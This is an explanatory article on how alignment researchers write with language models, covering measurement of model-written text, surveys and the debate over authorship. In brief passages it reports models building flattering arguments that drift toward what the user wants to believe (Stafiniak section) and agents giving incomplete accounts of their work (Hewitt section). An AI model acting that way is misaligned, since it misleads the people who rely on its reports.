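# Using language models to write alignment research papers and posts

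## How alignment researchers write with language models

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Some of it appears as papers at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and as preprints on arXiv, a server that does not require peer review. Much of the rest appears as forum posts. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for technical alignment work, and the EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI. Forum posts are not peer reviewed before they appear. LessWrong administrators review new users' submissions, but approved users' posts go live without a person checking them, and criticism comes afterwards in the comments.

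Language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini write and edit prose on request. They came into wide use after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and alignment researchers now use them for anything from fixing commas to writing whole texts.

### From proofreading to writing on request

Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot 500 quiz questions, each with the right answer included in the prompt as a hint, and finds that the chatbot's written reasoning mentions the hint on 200 of them. She then uses a language model to help write a 2,000-word post about this result. How much of the wording is the model's depends on what she asks it to do.

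If she asks only for proofreading, she has already written all 2,000 words. The model points out typos, a missing article and a percentage that doesn't match her table, and perhaps a dozen words change. Criticism of the draft can matter more, even if the post uses none of the model's wording. She asks what a sceptical reader would object to, and the model replies that the chatbot could have answered many of the questions without a hint. She reruns the count on the hard questions and writes the new paragraph herself.

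Researchers can also dictate a draft and have a model turn the recording into written prose. Speaking 2,000 words takes about fifteen minutes. Some researchers on LessWrong who do this also give the model samples of their earlier writing, then edit the output. How much of the wording comes from the model depends on how the author talks. One commenter uses it mostly to remove stuttering, while another rewords things, has second thoughts and adds to earlier sections while talking, then has the model organize the result.

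With line edits, the model proposes changes to single sentences and the researcher accepts or rejects each one. LessWrong's moderators count this as light editing if only a few sentences change, and as heavy editing if the model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. Either way, the result is model-edited text, which she wrote and the model revised. If she asks the model to rewrite the whole post, it changes nearly every sentence. The experiment, the argument and the order are still hers, but she now has to check that the rewrite kept them.

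Asking a model for a light edit does not reliably produce one. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had a range of models revise 2,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, once with a bare instruction to revise the sentences and once with a long brief for a professional academic editor. For every model except the older Claude 3 Haiku, the two sets of revisions were closer to each other than to the originals.

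When a researcher drafts from an outline, the model writes first and she edits. She provides twenty bullet points and her table of results, the model writes 2,000 words, and she cuts and corrects them. The facts come from her, but the first version of the transitions, emphasis and hedges comes from the model. When she relies on the model most, she just asks for a write-up in a sentence or two and reads the result. Both methods produce machine-written text, meaning text whose wording comes mostly from a model, whoever supplied the ideas. In the second case, the model may have done the experiment as well. The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel writes in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026) that prospective students send him paper drafts for which he would bet that a model thought of the project, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

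Readers also use models. Someone who won't read a 2,000-word post can have a chatbot summarize it in 150 words, and the researcher can't control which of her caveats the summary keeps.

Real papers mix these uses. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) describe how they used Claude in writing *SnapJudge*, a paper about detecting machine-written text. They drafted most of the main text themselves, had Claude polish it, and then revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had Claude translate them. Claude generated most of the first draft of the appendix. The label "AI-assisted" would cover all of these uses without distinguishing between them.

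### Counting words to find the models

It is hard to tell how much of a single paper a model wrote, but the influence of models is clear across large collections of papers, because models use certain words more often than people do. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of abstracts from the publisher MDPI containing "underscore" rose from 0.1% in 2021 to 2.5% in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words across 2.5 million full papers and found that 796 surged after 2022 and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". The shift was strongest in computer science. Most of the other trends it measured, such as those in the structure of papers, continued as before.

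Turning such shifts into a share of papers takes one more step, and Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the clearest version of it. Take the word "these". Its frequency in biomedical abstracts from 2018 to 2022, projected forward, implies that 33% of abstracts should have contained it in December 2025. In fact 50% did. Call the observed share $q$, the share expected from human writers $h$, the share in model-assisted abstracts $m$, and the proportion of abstracts with model assistance $\beta$. Then

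$$q = (1-\beta)h + \beta m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{q-h}{m-h}.$$

Nobody knows $m$, but it cannot exceed 1, so $\beta$ must be at least $(0.50-0.33)/(1-0.33)$, or 25%. A single word gives only this lower bound, so Holzwarth and colleagues count papers that contain at least one word from a large set of markers, chosen so that almost every model-assisted paper should contain one. That pushes $m$ close to 1 and the lower bound close to the true value. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025 showed signs of model assistance somewhere.

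In a simulation, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer, but the simulation took the human baseline as known. In real data the baseline is a projection, and the estimate depends heavily on it. With one fixed set of markers, 95% of the 2025 papers contained at least one, and Holzwarth and colleagues get a usage estimate of 68%, which implies a projected human baseline of about 84%. If people had picked up the models' vocabulary and reached 90% unaided, the same formula would give 50%. The estimate could also be too low, since some authors now avoid words known as signs of model use. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to both newer models and embarrassed writers.

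In an older approach, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) generated their own sample of model text. They treated a collection of papers as a mixture of human and model text, each with its own word frequencies, and found the proportion that best fit the words in the collection. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies the same procedure to conference papers. Liang's study eventually covered 1,121,912 papers up to September 2024. Model text grew most and fastest in computer science, reaching an estimated 23% of abstracts by that month. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the study as a chapter. The method's weakness is that the sample of model text depends on which models and prompts the researchers choose. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams using this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18%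 and 35%.

In the other landmark study from those years, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of those from 2024, as *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports. That figure is a lower bound, though people often quote it as an estimate. A newer method by Kobak and Holzwarth, applied to a somewhat different collection, puts the 2024 share at 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers.

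### Computer science now

For computer science, the recent figures come from word counts and detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used both on arXiv abstracts. Their word-count method wrongly found model text in 1.9% of ordinary papers from before ChatGPT, which they corrected for. Huang and colleagues took one prose passage per paper from at least several hundred papers with proofs each month. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, scored 5.7 million sections and abstracts from arXiv papers in all fields.

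| Text and method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts, reviews excluded, word counts (Elazar and Antoniak) | 6.2% | – | 18.9% | – |
| The same kind of abstracts, Pangram detector (Elazar and Antoniak) | 2.7% | – | 23.3% | – |
| Prose passages in computer science papers with proofs, detector (Huang and colleagues) | 1.0% | 4.3% | 21.3% | 42.5% (to August) |
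| Paper sections, all arXiv fields, detector (Li and colleagues) | 4.1% | – | – | 25.4% (to July) |
| Full biomedical papers, word counts (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 19% | 52% | 77% | – |

The rows conflict less than they seem to, because the biomedical row counts papers in which a model was used for any part, while Huang's row counts single passages. If passages were independent, a paper with five of them would contain at least one flagged passage 94% of the time at the 2026 rate of 42.5%. They are surely not independent, so the true share of papers is below 94%, but it is well above 42.5%.

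Even 42.5% is probably too low, because Huang and colleagues' detector caught fewer than half of the test passages written by two new models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with about nine in ten by earlier leading models. Their monthly figure for computer science peaked at 47.6% in May 2026 and was 40.8% in August. Li and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off in some AI-related fields and suggest that the models' style may have changed. That seems more likely than authors giving up the models.

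This evidence doesn't show how much of the writing these authors leave to models. Li's detector also estimates how the model was used, and for most flagged text it predicts polishing or paraphrasing, with under 2% written from scratch. Huang's three-way detector finds the reverse, classifying at most 1.1% of recent arXiv text as polished in any month and up to 31.1% as generated. Each detector learned its categories from examples that its makers produced with particular prompts. Huang's polished examples all came from one short request to improve fluency and clarity, and the generated ones came from a model given the rest of the paper. A passage drafted from an author's notes, or rewritten three times, fits neither category well. The counts are therefore much stronger evidence that a model was used than of who wrote the sentences.

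### What researchers report

In surveys that covered both editing and drafting with language models, researchers reported editing much more often. Liao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Research Tools*, surveyed 816 published researchers between November 2023 and April 2024. According to Holzwarth and colleagues' table of the results, 50% used models to fix grammar or rephrase, 24% to rewrite in another style and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% had used a model to edit a paper, 8% to write a first draft and 8% to summarize other people's papers. By mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley reported using models for writing assistance. The samples and questions differ too much to show a trend, and people may under-report their use.

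No known survey asks alignment researchers specifically how they write with today's models. The closest, *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, predates the practice. A team building language-model tools for alignment researchers used it to ask them about their work habits, and jacquesthibs (2022) posted the results as *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out. There is also no known count of machine-written forum posts, only impressions. For example, a LessWrong commenter defending the site's policy writes of a "daily deluge" of new users with poor machine-written submissions.

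Computer science is the remaining stand-in for alignment research, though a loose one. Elazar and Antoniak found rates from 6.7% in robotics to 20.2% in computers and society, averaged over the years they sampled, with artificial intelligence at 13.0% and machine learning at 9.9%. Alignment papers appear in several of these categories. People who work with language models all day probably don't write with them much less than other computer scientists do, but some object to the practice on principle, and nobody has measured the net effect.

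There are four views on how researchers should write with language models. Some think researchers should write every word themselves. Others accept drafting with a model, provided the author can stand behind the result. The forums favour labels, so that a model may write but readers can see where it did. Conferences mostly hold the named authors responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. These views differ on whether a model should supply any of the words, whether readers must know about it, and who is responsible for mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact: whether using a model loses the author's meaning, makes the prose worse to read or harms the author's thinking, and whether anyone can enforce a rule.

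## The case for writing every word yourself

In 2024 a LessWrong user posted a complaint of about sixty words titled *Please do not use AI to write for you*. The user wrote that chatbots had clearly helped write several recent articles on the site, and that these articles were verbose, argued both sides of everything and concluded nothing. As a demonstration, the user included GPT-4o's attempt at an article making the same case, which took nine paragraphs and 875 words. A commenter found that only one sentence of it stated the user's complaint. Most of the rest was argument about authenticity and trust that the user had never made.

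This is weak evidence about today's models. It is one output from an old model, and another commenter pointed out that the prompt described the verbose style in detail, which may have led GPT-4o to produce it. When commenters asked for concise prose, they got shorter articles that still contained the material about authenticity. That material is the more serious fault in research writing, because it attributes claims to the author that the author didn't make.

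The essayist Gwern replied by proposing a rule, *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, that would let people post machine-written text if they marked it as a sample, or if they first improved it and checked that its references exist and support what it says. Gwern's reason is that an author should never put much less effort into writing a comment than readers put into reading it. An author can work hard on a model's draft and still leave many of its sentences in place, so people who want to rule out machine wording itself need a further reason.

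### Words as testimony

The most ambitious argument comes from TsviBT's LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). He argues that readers care mainly about the mind that produced a text, and that as of 2025, a model's text has no mind of the relevant kind behind it. He concludes that a model's text can't do for readers what a person's text does, and that nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

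TsviBT denies that a text "screens off" the thought behind it, which would mean that once you know the text, learning how it came about tells you nothing more. The argument for screening off is that readers see only the words, so identical texts have the same effect on them even if the thoughts behind them were quite different. But suppose a post contains the sentence "I tried this on three other models and the effect disappeared." That sentence is evidence about the three models if a researcher typed it after running the experiments, but not if a chatbot added it because posts of this kind tend to have such a sentence.

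A commenter answered that texts don't come out identical by accident, so whatever process made them match must have done comparable work. TsviBT replied that this only holds for texts that contain a lot of information. Whether an effect disappeared is a yes-or-no question, and a guess will often be right. He compared this to the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching wins two times in three if the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, but one time in two if he opened a door at random and happened to find a goat. The contestant sees the same thing either way, so he has to know how the host chose to work out the odds. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, calls machine texts that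 nobody can tell from human ones "epistemic doppelgängers", and argues that mass-produced text erodes accountability.

The other half of TsviBT's case is accountability. He argues that people who assert something vouch that they believe it, that they came to believe it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that they will take questions about it. They also stake some of their reputation, because readers roughly keep track of who is reliable about what. An author who turns out to be wrong can't undo the damage to their reputation by explaining that a chatbot wrote that part.

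Questions also let readers trace a claim to its origin. In TsviBT's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both relied on Eve, David has one source rather than two, and he needs to find that out. TsviBT thinks such tracing is hopeless when the text is machine-written, because such text consists of unsourced summaries of what people generally say.

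Many statements, though, are about the world, and readers can check them no matter who wrote them. One commenter listed machine-written texts they would gladly read, including a plain-language version of a computer-checked proof and forecasts from a model that had beaten human experts. Another commenter contrasted two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a whole number. The other collects war veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both posts, the counterexample would still be valid, but the accounts would be worthless.

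A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Anyone able to check the proof could rely on it without having to question the AI about it.

TsviBT largely agreed with the first commenter's list but said it left out a lot: people reporting their own experiences, people who have followed something for years, and people with good evidence that others can't easily verify. A typical alignment post contains both claims that readers can check and claims they have to take on trust. If the researcher whose chatbot mentioned the hint on 200 of 500 quiz questions publishes the transcripts, anyone can check her count. But readers have to take her word that she chose the questions before seeing any results, or that the transcripts she read closely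 looked typical. The testimony argument is strong for claims like these and fairly weak for the count.

The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris published a LessWrong post he had produced with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited substantially. A commenter singled out a first-person remark about spending a lot of time online as a teenager as the sort of line that would be worthless if a model had made it up. Shlegeris then posted his original draft, which contained the remark word for word.

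Several critics instead disputed the premise about minds. They said that models run code, look things up and correct themselves, so it is wrong to claim that nothing is investigating. One commenter replied that the argument doesn't need the premise, because even if a model has a mind, its text still isn't *your* testimony. That version is narrower and harder to attack, but it raises the question of whether you can make the text yours by endorsing it. Philosophers discuss a similar idea as assertion by proxy, where one party speaks on behalf of another. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), the idea applies at best when a chatbot generates text for a person or organization that endorses whatever it produces. A researcher who reads and approves each sentence before publishing seems to have a better claim to the text than someone who gives that kind of blanket endorsement.

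TsviBT concedes of machine text that "the more you change it, the less my objection applies." In a later comment he says the objection also weakens for an author who changes nothing, provided they checked so thoroughly that they would have changed any of a hundred points had it been wrong. He writes in his synopsis that machine text "categorically" fails to do the job of human text, but this concession makes the failure a matter of degree. The objection then depends on how closely the author has checked the sentences, and a person could in principle do that with a model's draft. TsviBT expects that anyone who did would end up replacing most of the words.

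Human authors also publish things they can't defend. One commenter observed that ghostwriters raise nearly the same problem, which stayed small only because they are expensive. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) defends having a model draft a whole paper, arguing that this can, under certain conditions, resemble senior authorship, which many fields already accept. TsviBT applies his standard to human writing too. He says that repeating a Wikipedia summary uncritically and without citing it is about as bad as slipping in machine-written paragraphs. So human failings don't refute his standard, but they do show that typing the words yourself doesn't guarantee meeting it.

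### If it's surprising, if it isn't

TsviBT also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of assertion. If a model's text contains something surprising, you shouldn't post it until you've investigated it thoroughly, because you don't know that it's right. Once you have, you know enough to write something better yourself, even if you only write down the most interesting things you learned. If the text contains nothing surprising, he sees no reason to post it. He would rather read what the author would have typed into the prompt. For example, instead of asking a model for three paragraphs on why countries must enforce their borders, an author could just write that they must.

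The point about uninvestigated surprises seems right. The claim that a thorough investigator can always write something better is much less convincing, since knowing a subject doesn't make someone a good or fast writer. A commenter called this claim "not obvious" and thought that editing the model's text and disclosing it was perfectly acceptable.

Text that is unsurprising to one reader may be new to another. A newcomer can't follow the post without an explanation of why researchers put hints in quiz questions, even though a specialist already knows it. A researcher might also give a model twenty bullet points and a table to write up. These notes contain everything new in the finished post, but many readers would still prefer the post. The dilemma is most convincing as an objection to inflating a short thought into a long text, like the sixty words that became 875.

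### Clear prose as a sign of clear thought

Justis Mills, who edits drafts for LessWrong's feedback service, makes a simpler argument in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (March 2026). If you write about something you don't understand well, the draft will be a mess until you sort out the idea. Readers could therefore take clear prose as a sign that someone had worked the idea out. A model writes clear prose whether the idea is good or hopeless, so readers can no longer infer much from it.

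Some invented numbers show how much a reader loses. Say half of all writers have a clear idea. Those who do write clearly 60% of the time, and those who don't manage it 10% of the time. Then the chance that a clear piece of prose has a clear idea behind it is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.10} \approx 86\%.$$

Now let half of the writers in each group use a model that produces clear prose 95% of the time regardless of the idea. The 60% becomes 77.5%, the 10% becomes 52.5%, and the chance drops to

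$$\frac{0.775}{0.775+0.525} \approx 60\%.$$

A reader who can't tell who used a model has to apply the lower figure to everyone, including people who wrote every word themselves.

Mills thinks the usual requests to a language model make a draft worse. If an author asks Claude for citations where no good ones exist, it will link to mediocre write-ups as though they were authoritative. If asked to find flaws in a muddled argument, it will raise more or less random issues, which the author then hedges against. The result has sources and plenty of caveats but no considered thought. When Mills suspects he is reading something like this, he stops much sooner than he would over typos or broken English.

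He admits he was tempted himself. He was revising an academic paper's abstract to satisfy its reviewers, with several more papers waiting, and the project's owner had encouraged him to use AI to meet the deadlines. He gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments, and the abstract it wrote looked good. He wrote his own from scratch anyway, and while doing so he noticed that Claude's version included unnecessary material and stressed points that weren't very important. He had missed these problems when skimming it. Claude's draft was still useful for reminding him which paper this was and what the reviewers wanted. Afterwards he showed his abstract to Claude, which raised two nitpicks. He agreed with one and fixed it in his own words.

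It's a good story, but it is a single case, and Mills compares writing with *skimming*. Reading Claude's abstract slowly and suspiciously might have revealed the same faults, though people may not read that way when a draft already looks good.

The main criticism in the comments was that Mills only notices the bad cases. If machine prose is good and lacks the usual tics, he will take it for human writing, so it will never count against his belief. The critic recalled audiophiles who were sure they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed files. They could when the MP3s were poor, and whenever they couldn't, they assumed they were listening to the uncompressed version. Only blind tests can settle this, and some exist. Mills answered that if anyone can fool him, "we both win". He compared his advice to a warning not to go cave diving, which a few experts can safely ignore. The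 people making the mistake don't know they're bad at it, so an exception for the skilled wouldn't help them.

The criticism weakens Mills's claim that attentive readers will recognize machine prose, but it does less damage to his argument about evidence. When readers don't recognize machine prose, they give the author full credit for clear thinking, whether or not there was any. Undetected machine prose therefore makes clear writing less reliable as evidence of clear thinking than clumsy machine prose does.

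A better objection is that the link was never that strong. One commenter remembered from English class that people could write fluently about nothing long before ChatGPT. Another pointed out that most scientists write papers in a second language, and that their broken English makes them sound less intelligent than they are. Mills partly agrees, holding that an unclear idea will come out as a mess but granting that a clear one may too, because writing is hard. A model can help people with clear ideas by fixing prose that makes their thinking look worse than it is.

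The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, makes a related case about whole texts. Nobody has time to evaluate every argument on its merits, so readers need evidence about which ones deserve their time. He argues that an expert's choice of the words is such evidence, and would be even if a model produced an identical text. Commenters replied that publication in a top journal is already such strong evidence that it hardly matters who or what wrote the paper. Another commenter disagreed, because even top journals vary a lot in quality and the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees. The reply about journals has less force in alignment research, because forum posts are not refereed before they appear and readers at first have only the author's name and the text to go on.

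### A human first draft

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has turned this view into rules for his students in his *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*. It requires a person to write the first draft of everything, from papers to Slack messages. Hewitt argues that writing clarifies what you understand, and that an AI draft anchors authors too strongly, so they stay close to it even when they edit it substantially.

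Hewitt is most convincing about mathematics. He often notices a detail he has been glossing over only when he first writes the equations out properly. A student who writes out the maths and then finds that the code does something else has caught a bug or a misunderstanding. If a model derives the equations from code that a model also wrote, the two will probably agree, and nobody will have checked either against what the student meant to do.

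Hewitt reports the anchoring effect from his own observation and offers no measurements. Schwitzgebel suggests it may occur because it's easy to let an approximate word stand once it's on the page. Experts also don't know everything that guides their choice of words, so they can't check a draft for it.

In *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, Grunewald (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph introducing the problem of AI chip smuggling, on which he has published research. He calls the six sentences it wrote "not terrible" but raises eight objections to them. For instance, Claude wrote that the chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are compact. But smugglers mostly move whole servers, which aren't compact, and they tend to relabel the goods and ship them openly, so size hardly matters. Claude also gave a range of estimates for the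 number of smuggled chips that was literally accurate but misleading, because the low end is almost certainly wrong. Grunewald doubts that he would have spotted most of these problems in a field he didn't know.

Claude had only a one-line request, though, so the test is better evidence of how it writes unaided than of how it writes from an author's notes. Grunewald reports similar trouble when he gives Claude a full meeting transcript and examples of his own summaries, but he doesn't show those outputs.

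Hewitt's other rules apply whoever wrote the draft. One is that students should be able to answer a labmate's first reasonable question about their work without asking their AI assistant, which they could do even if a model wrote the paper. They don't have to know everything. Hewitt says he has no idea when Python frees memory while his own model is running, and that's fine, because no labmate needs to know. This rule is close to TsviBT's demand that assertions be open to questions, and a supervisor can test it in a weekly meeting.

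Hewitt also holds students to two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. Quantity means giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Hewitt finds that AI agents say both too much and too little. They will mention that an experiment used weight decay, a standard training setting that everyone had assumed, but not that they capped the model's reasoning at 500 tokens when the work needs thousands. Quality means not saying things you lack evidence for. If an agent reports that it fixed a bug, and the student tells Hewitt that the bug didn't matter without having understood it, Hewitt can't work out which earlier results to distrust.

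The last rule is to be in charge of your technical terms. A good paper defines a few and keeps them separate from its intuitions. For example, it's an intuition that a residual connection is like a highway for information, while the definition is that it turns a function $f(x)$ into $g(x) = f(x) + x$. Hewitt writes that models produce a stream of technical-sounding phrases that nobody has defined, such as "the critical flow". Students have to remove them or replace them with the agreed terms.

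### What these authors still use models for

None of these writers avoids models. Mills has Claude look for sources, then checks them as he would a new intern's and expects to discard most of them. He also has it check facts, knowing it will miss some errors and flag things that are fine. Hewitt expects his students to use agents for code and allows AI help with the diagrams in a first draft. TsviBT doesn't object to someone asking a model for examples, then verifying them and explaining what they demonstrate.

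Grunewald permits the most. Models may transcribe, search, analyse data, brainstorm and criticize drafts. They may also tighten a passage, as long as a person deliberately accepts or rejects every edit, so "every word yourself" overstates his position. Authors may quote a model's answer if they label it as such. But he makes no exception for people who struggle to write in English. They can write in their own language and have a model translate, preferably saying so. He thinks models preserve meaning better when they translate than when they draft from bullet points.

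Grunewald acknowledges that it may seem odd to let a model brainstorm and analyse but not write, when all three involve thinking. He isn't sure how to resolve this, but his best guess is that the other uses are fine as long as you afterwards have to put what you believe into your own words.

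## The case for drafting with a model and standing behind the result

Other alignment researchers let a model supply much of the wording. They argue that the text is still theirs if they did the thinking and would defend its claims. They differ a lot in how much they leave to the model.

### Dictation, outlines and instruction files

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of neural networks. He often starts a post by dictating a rough draft, as he explained in a comment on LessWrong's announcement of its current rules. He gives Gemini the audio, samples of his past writing and instructions to keep his voice as far as possible, then edits the output until he is happy with it. The output usually sounds enough like him to need only light editing.

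Nanda listed four popular posts he wrote with substantial help from a model, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*. He also credited Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 2025 post. The four listed posts all scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector, and the moderators who looked at them did not object. So a model can contribute a lot to a widely read post without leaving obvious traces. Other authors may not do as well, since Nanda dictates a whole draft before involving the model and has years of published writing for it to imitate.

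An author can agree with everything in a draft and still badly misjudge how it will read. Two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, another LessWrong user praised the same method, with Claude, and hadn't noticed it adding or omitting any points. Later they reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless" and replaced nearly every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation. The transcripts would have been a reasonable explanation for the author three months earlier, but hardly anyone else could have followed them.

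Buck Shlegeris wrote a post with Claude Opus 4.1 because he wanted to write faster and better. He gave Claude a detailed outline, an earlier draft with a different structure, and one of his essays as a sample of his style. They went back and forth a lot before he took over the editing. The quality of Claude's prose shocked him. One reader who usually likes his posts downvoted this one. Shlegeris agreed that its argument was less well structured than usual, but said that was his own fault.

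Nanda's advice for papers is more cautious than his practice on the forum. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he recommends that authors start by compressing a project into one to three claims. To do this, they can describe the project to someone, plan a talk, or give a model their research notes and ask it to summarize the key points. After each attempt, they should consider what is missing, unnecessary or misleading. They then expand the claims into an outline of the introduction, an outline of the whole paper, and finally prose. An author who gets stuck on the prose can give a model the outline and some relevant papers and ask for a first draft. Nanda warns against just copying that draft into the paper, but it may contain a good idea, and if it's bad, frustration with it can be enough to get the author writing.

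Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, co-writes posts with Claude. One LessWrong reader calls them "cyborg written", a term for text that mixes a person's and a model's contributions throughout. The reader notices signs of a language model in some sentences, but finds the newer posts as useful as the older ones and sees them come out more often. This is one reader's impression from outside, and it doesn't show which sentences Claude wrote. Any rule that requires authors to label the model's part would also be hard to apply to text this mixed.

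A more conservative method is to take a model's suggestions but type every change yourself. A LessWrong user who works this way finds the idea of publishing a model's text "emotionally yuck", but thinks it would be weird not to ask for suggestions on anything important. A moderator replied that not asking for them in serious writing is arguably a mistake. In LessWrong's editor, authors can let a model comment on a draft without letting it change the text. Typing makes the author slow down over each change, but they can still copy the model's sentences word for word.

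Researchers can also write down their standards for the model to follow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and treats it as instructions. Maksym Andriushchenko, an AI safety researcher, posted one for writing and polishing papers, *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026). Its rules come from public advice by Nanda, Ethan Perez, Jakob Foerster and Jacob Steinhardt. Under these rules, an abstract should open with something uncontroversial that places the paper in its subfield, then establish what is unknown or needed. Technical terms should stay the same throughout the paper. Verbs should come early in the sentence, and writers should cut about a third of the words in a first draft.

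Claude can apply those rules from the text alone. Others in the file depend on things only the researcher may know, such as whether she formed her hypothesis before seeing the result, or whether she tuned the competing methods as carefully as her own. The rule to drop hedges such as "may" almost always could do damage, although another rule is to match confidence to the evidence. If Claude deletes the "may" from "hints may change the answer", the paper makes a stronger claim than its author did. The file also omits Nanda's warning about copying a model's draft, so the researcher has to remember that herself. Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing* is a more ambitious instruction file that covers the whole process from designing a study to submitting the paper. It comes installed by default with an agent from the AI company Nous Research.

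### Getting ideas out of the drafts folder

The usual reason for working this way is time. Łukasz Stafiniak, who blogs about the philosophy of mind, makes this argument in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), an essay he wrote with Claude as a reply to Mills. He says he had been thinking about his topics for years, but his ideas stayed in notebooks and chat logs because writing them up for publication took more time than someone with a full-time job could spare. Now he develops an idea in conversation with Claude over several hours, and he publishes about one article a day. Mills wants people with clear ideas to write them up themselves. Stafiniak answers that for many of them the choice is "between AI-written and unwritten", because they would never do the writing themselves.

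He adds that people who know a subject deeply can find it harder to explain, because they see how everything in it is connected. In his experience, Claude is good at putting such ideas in an order that a newcomer can follow.

This is a good argument for authors whose ideas are worth the reader's time, but easier drafting also leads people to post ideas that aren't. According to one LessWrong moderator, the site gets about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day. The moderators skim and reject them in five to fifteen minutes, whereas checking whether any contain something worthwhile would take hours. Stafiniak would like readers to judge ideas on their merits, by asking whether a theory is consistent, fits the phenomena and engages with the literature, which is fair for one article but not feasible for a dozen a day.

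Some writers would instead answer the drafts-folder argument by publishing the prompt. *posting some prompts* quotes Jacob Falkovich, who argues that models write well enough if you tell them exactly what you want to say, to whom and how. He thinks readers should see that prompt for themselves. Byrne Hobart would like the prompt so he can have ChatGPT write the essay around his own interests. This works if there is a single good prompt, but often there isn't. The writer who quotes them tried to share prompts but could recover only a few of the originals. Stafiniak would have to publish a transcript of several hours of chat, and Nanda a recording of himself thinking aloud.

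Stafiniak openly credits Claude with some of the supporting arguments, examples and citations that come out of their conversations. He keeps them because they make an interesting picture, even where he would have written something else, and he compares his role to a curator's. He also warns that a current model can build a whole coherent case for a person's thesis, with evidence and implications, that drifts towards what the person would like to be true. He says he and Claude take this problem into account but haven't solved it. Choosing material because it is interesting seems unlikely to help, since flattering arguments will often be interesting too.

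### Writing in a second language

Researchers who write in a second language have more to gain. One of them, commenting on *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, recalls having to beg native speakers to correct papers for free when there was no money for a professional editor. The commenter says that with a model, scientists can write almost as fast as in their mother tongue.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this benefit in a study published in *Science*. They collected about 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science) between January 2018 and June 2024, and left the core AI fields out of their productivity estimates. They dated an author's adoption of language models to the first paper whose abstract looked model-assisted, then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no such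 signs. Adopters went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

The increase in papers posted was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and 89% on SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it was 24% on arXiv and 46% on SSRN.

Models may not have caused all of this increase. The method dates adoption from an author's first paper that looks model-assisted, so it may tend to place adoption in a productive period. People who take up new tools may also be getting faster for other reasons. Names and workplaces are only a rough guide to someone's first language. Still, most of these problems affect both groups, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence than either one alone.

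But more papers aren't necessarily better papers. Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of the prose by the length of its words and sentences. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of model use, but less likely if they were model-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. This supports Mills's worry that readers can no longer judge much about the thinking behind a text from how polished its prose is.

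It also limits what second-language authors gain. A model can stop awkward English from counting against them, but they won't get the credit that fluent writers used to get. The commenter who recalled begging for corrections says that almost all PhD application letters from non-native speakers now come in the same official-sounding machine English, so readers ignore the style. A letter written well in a human style stands out.

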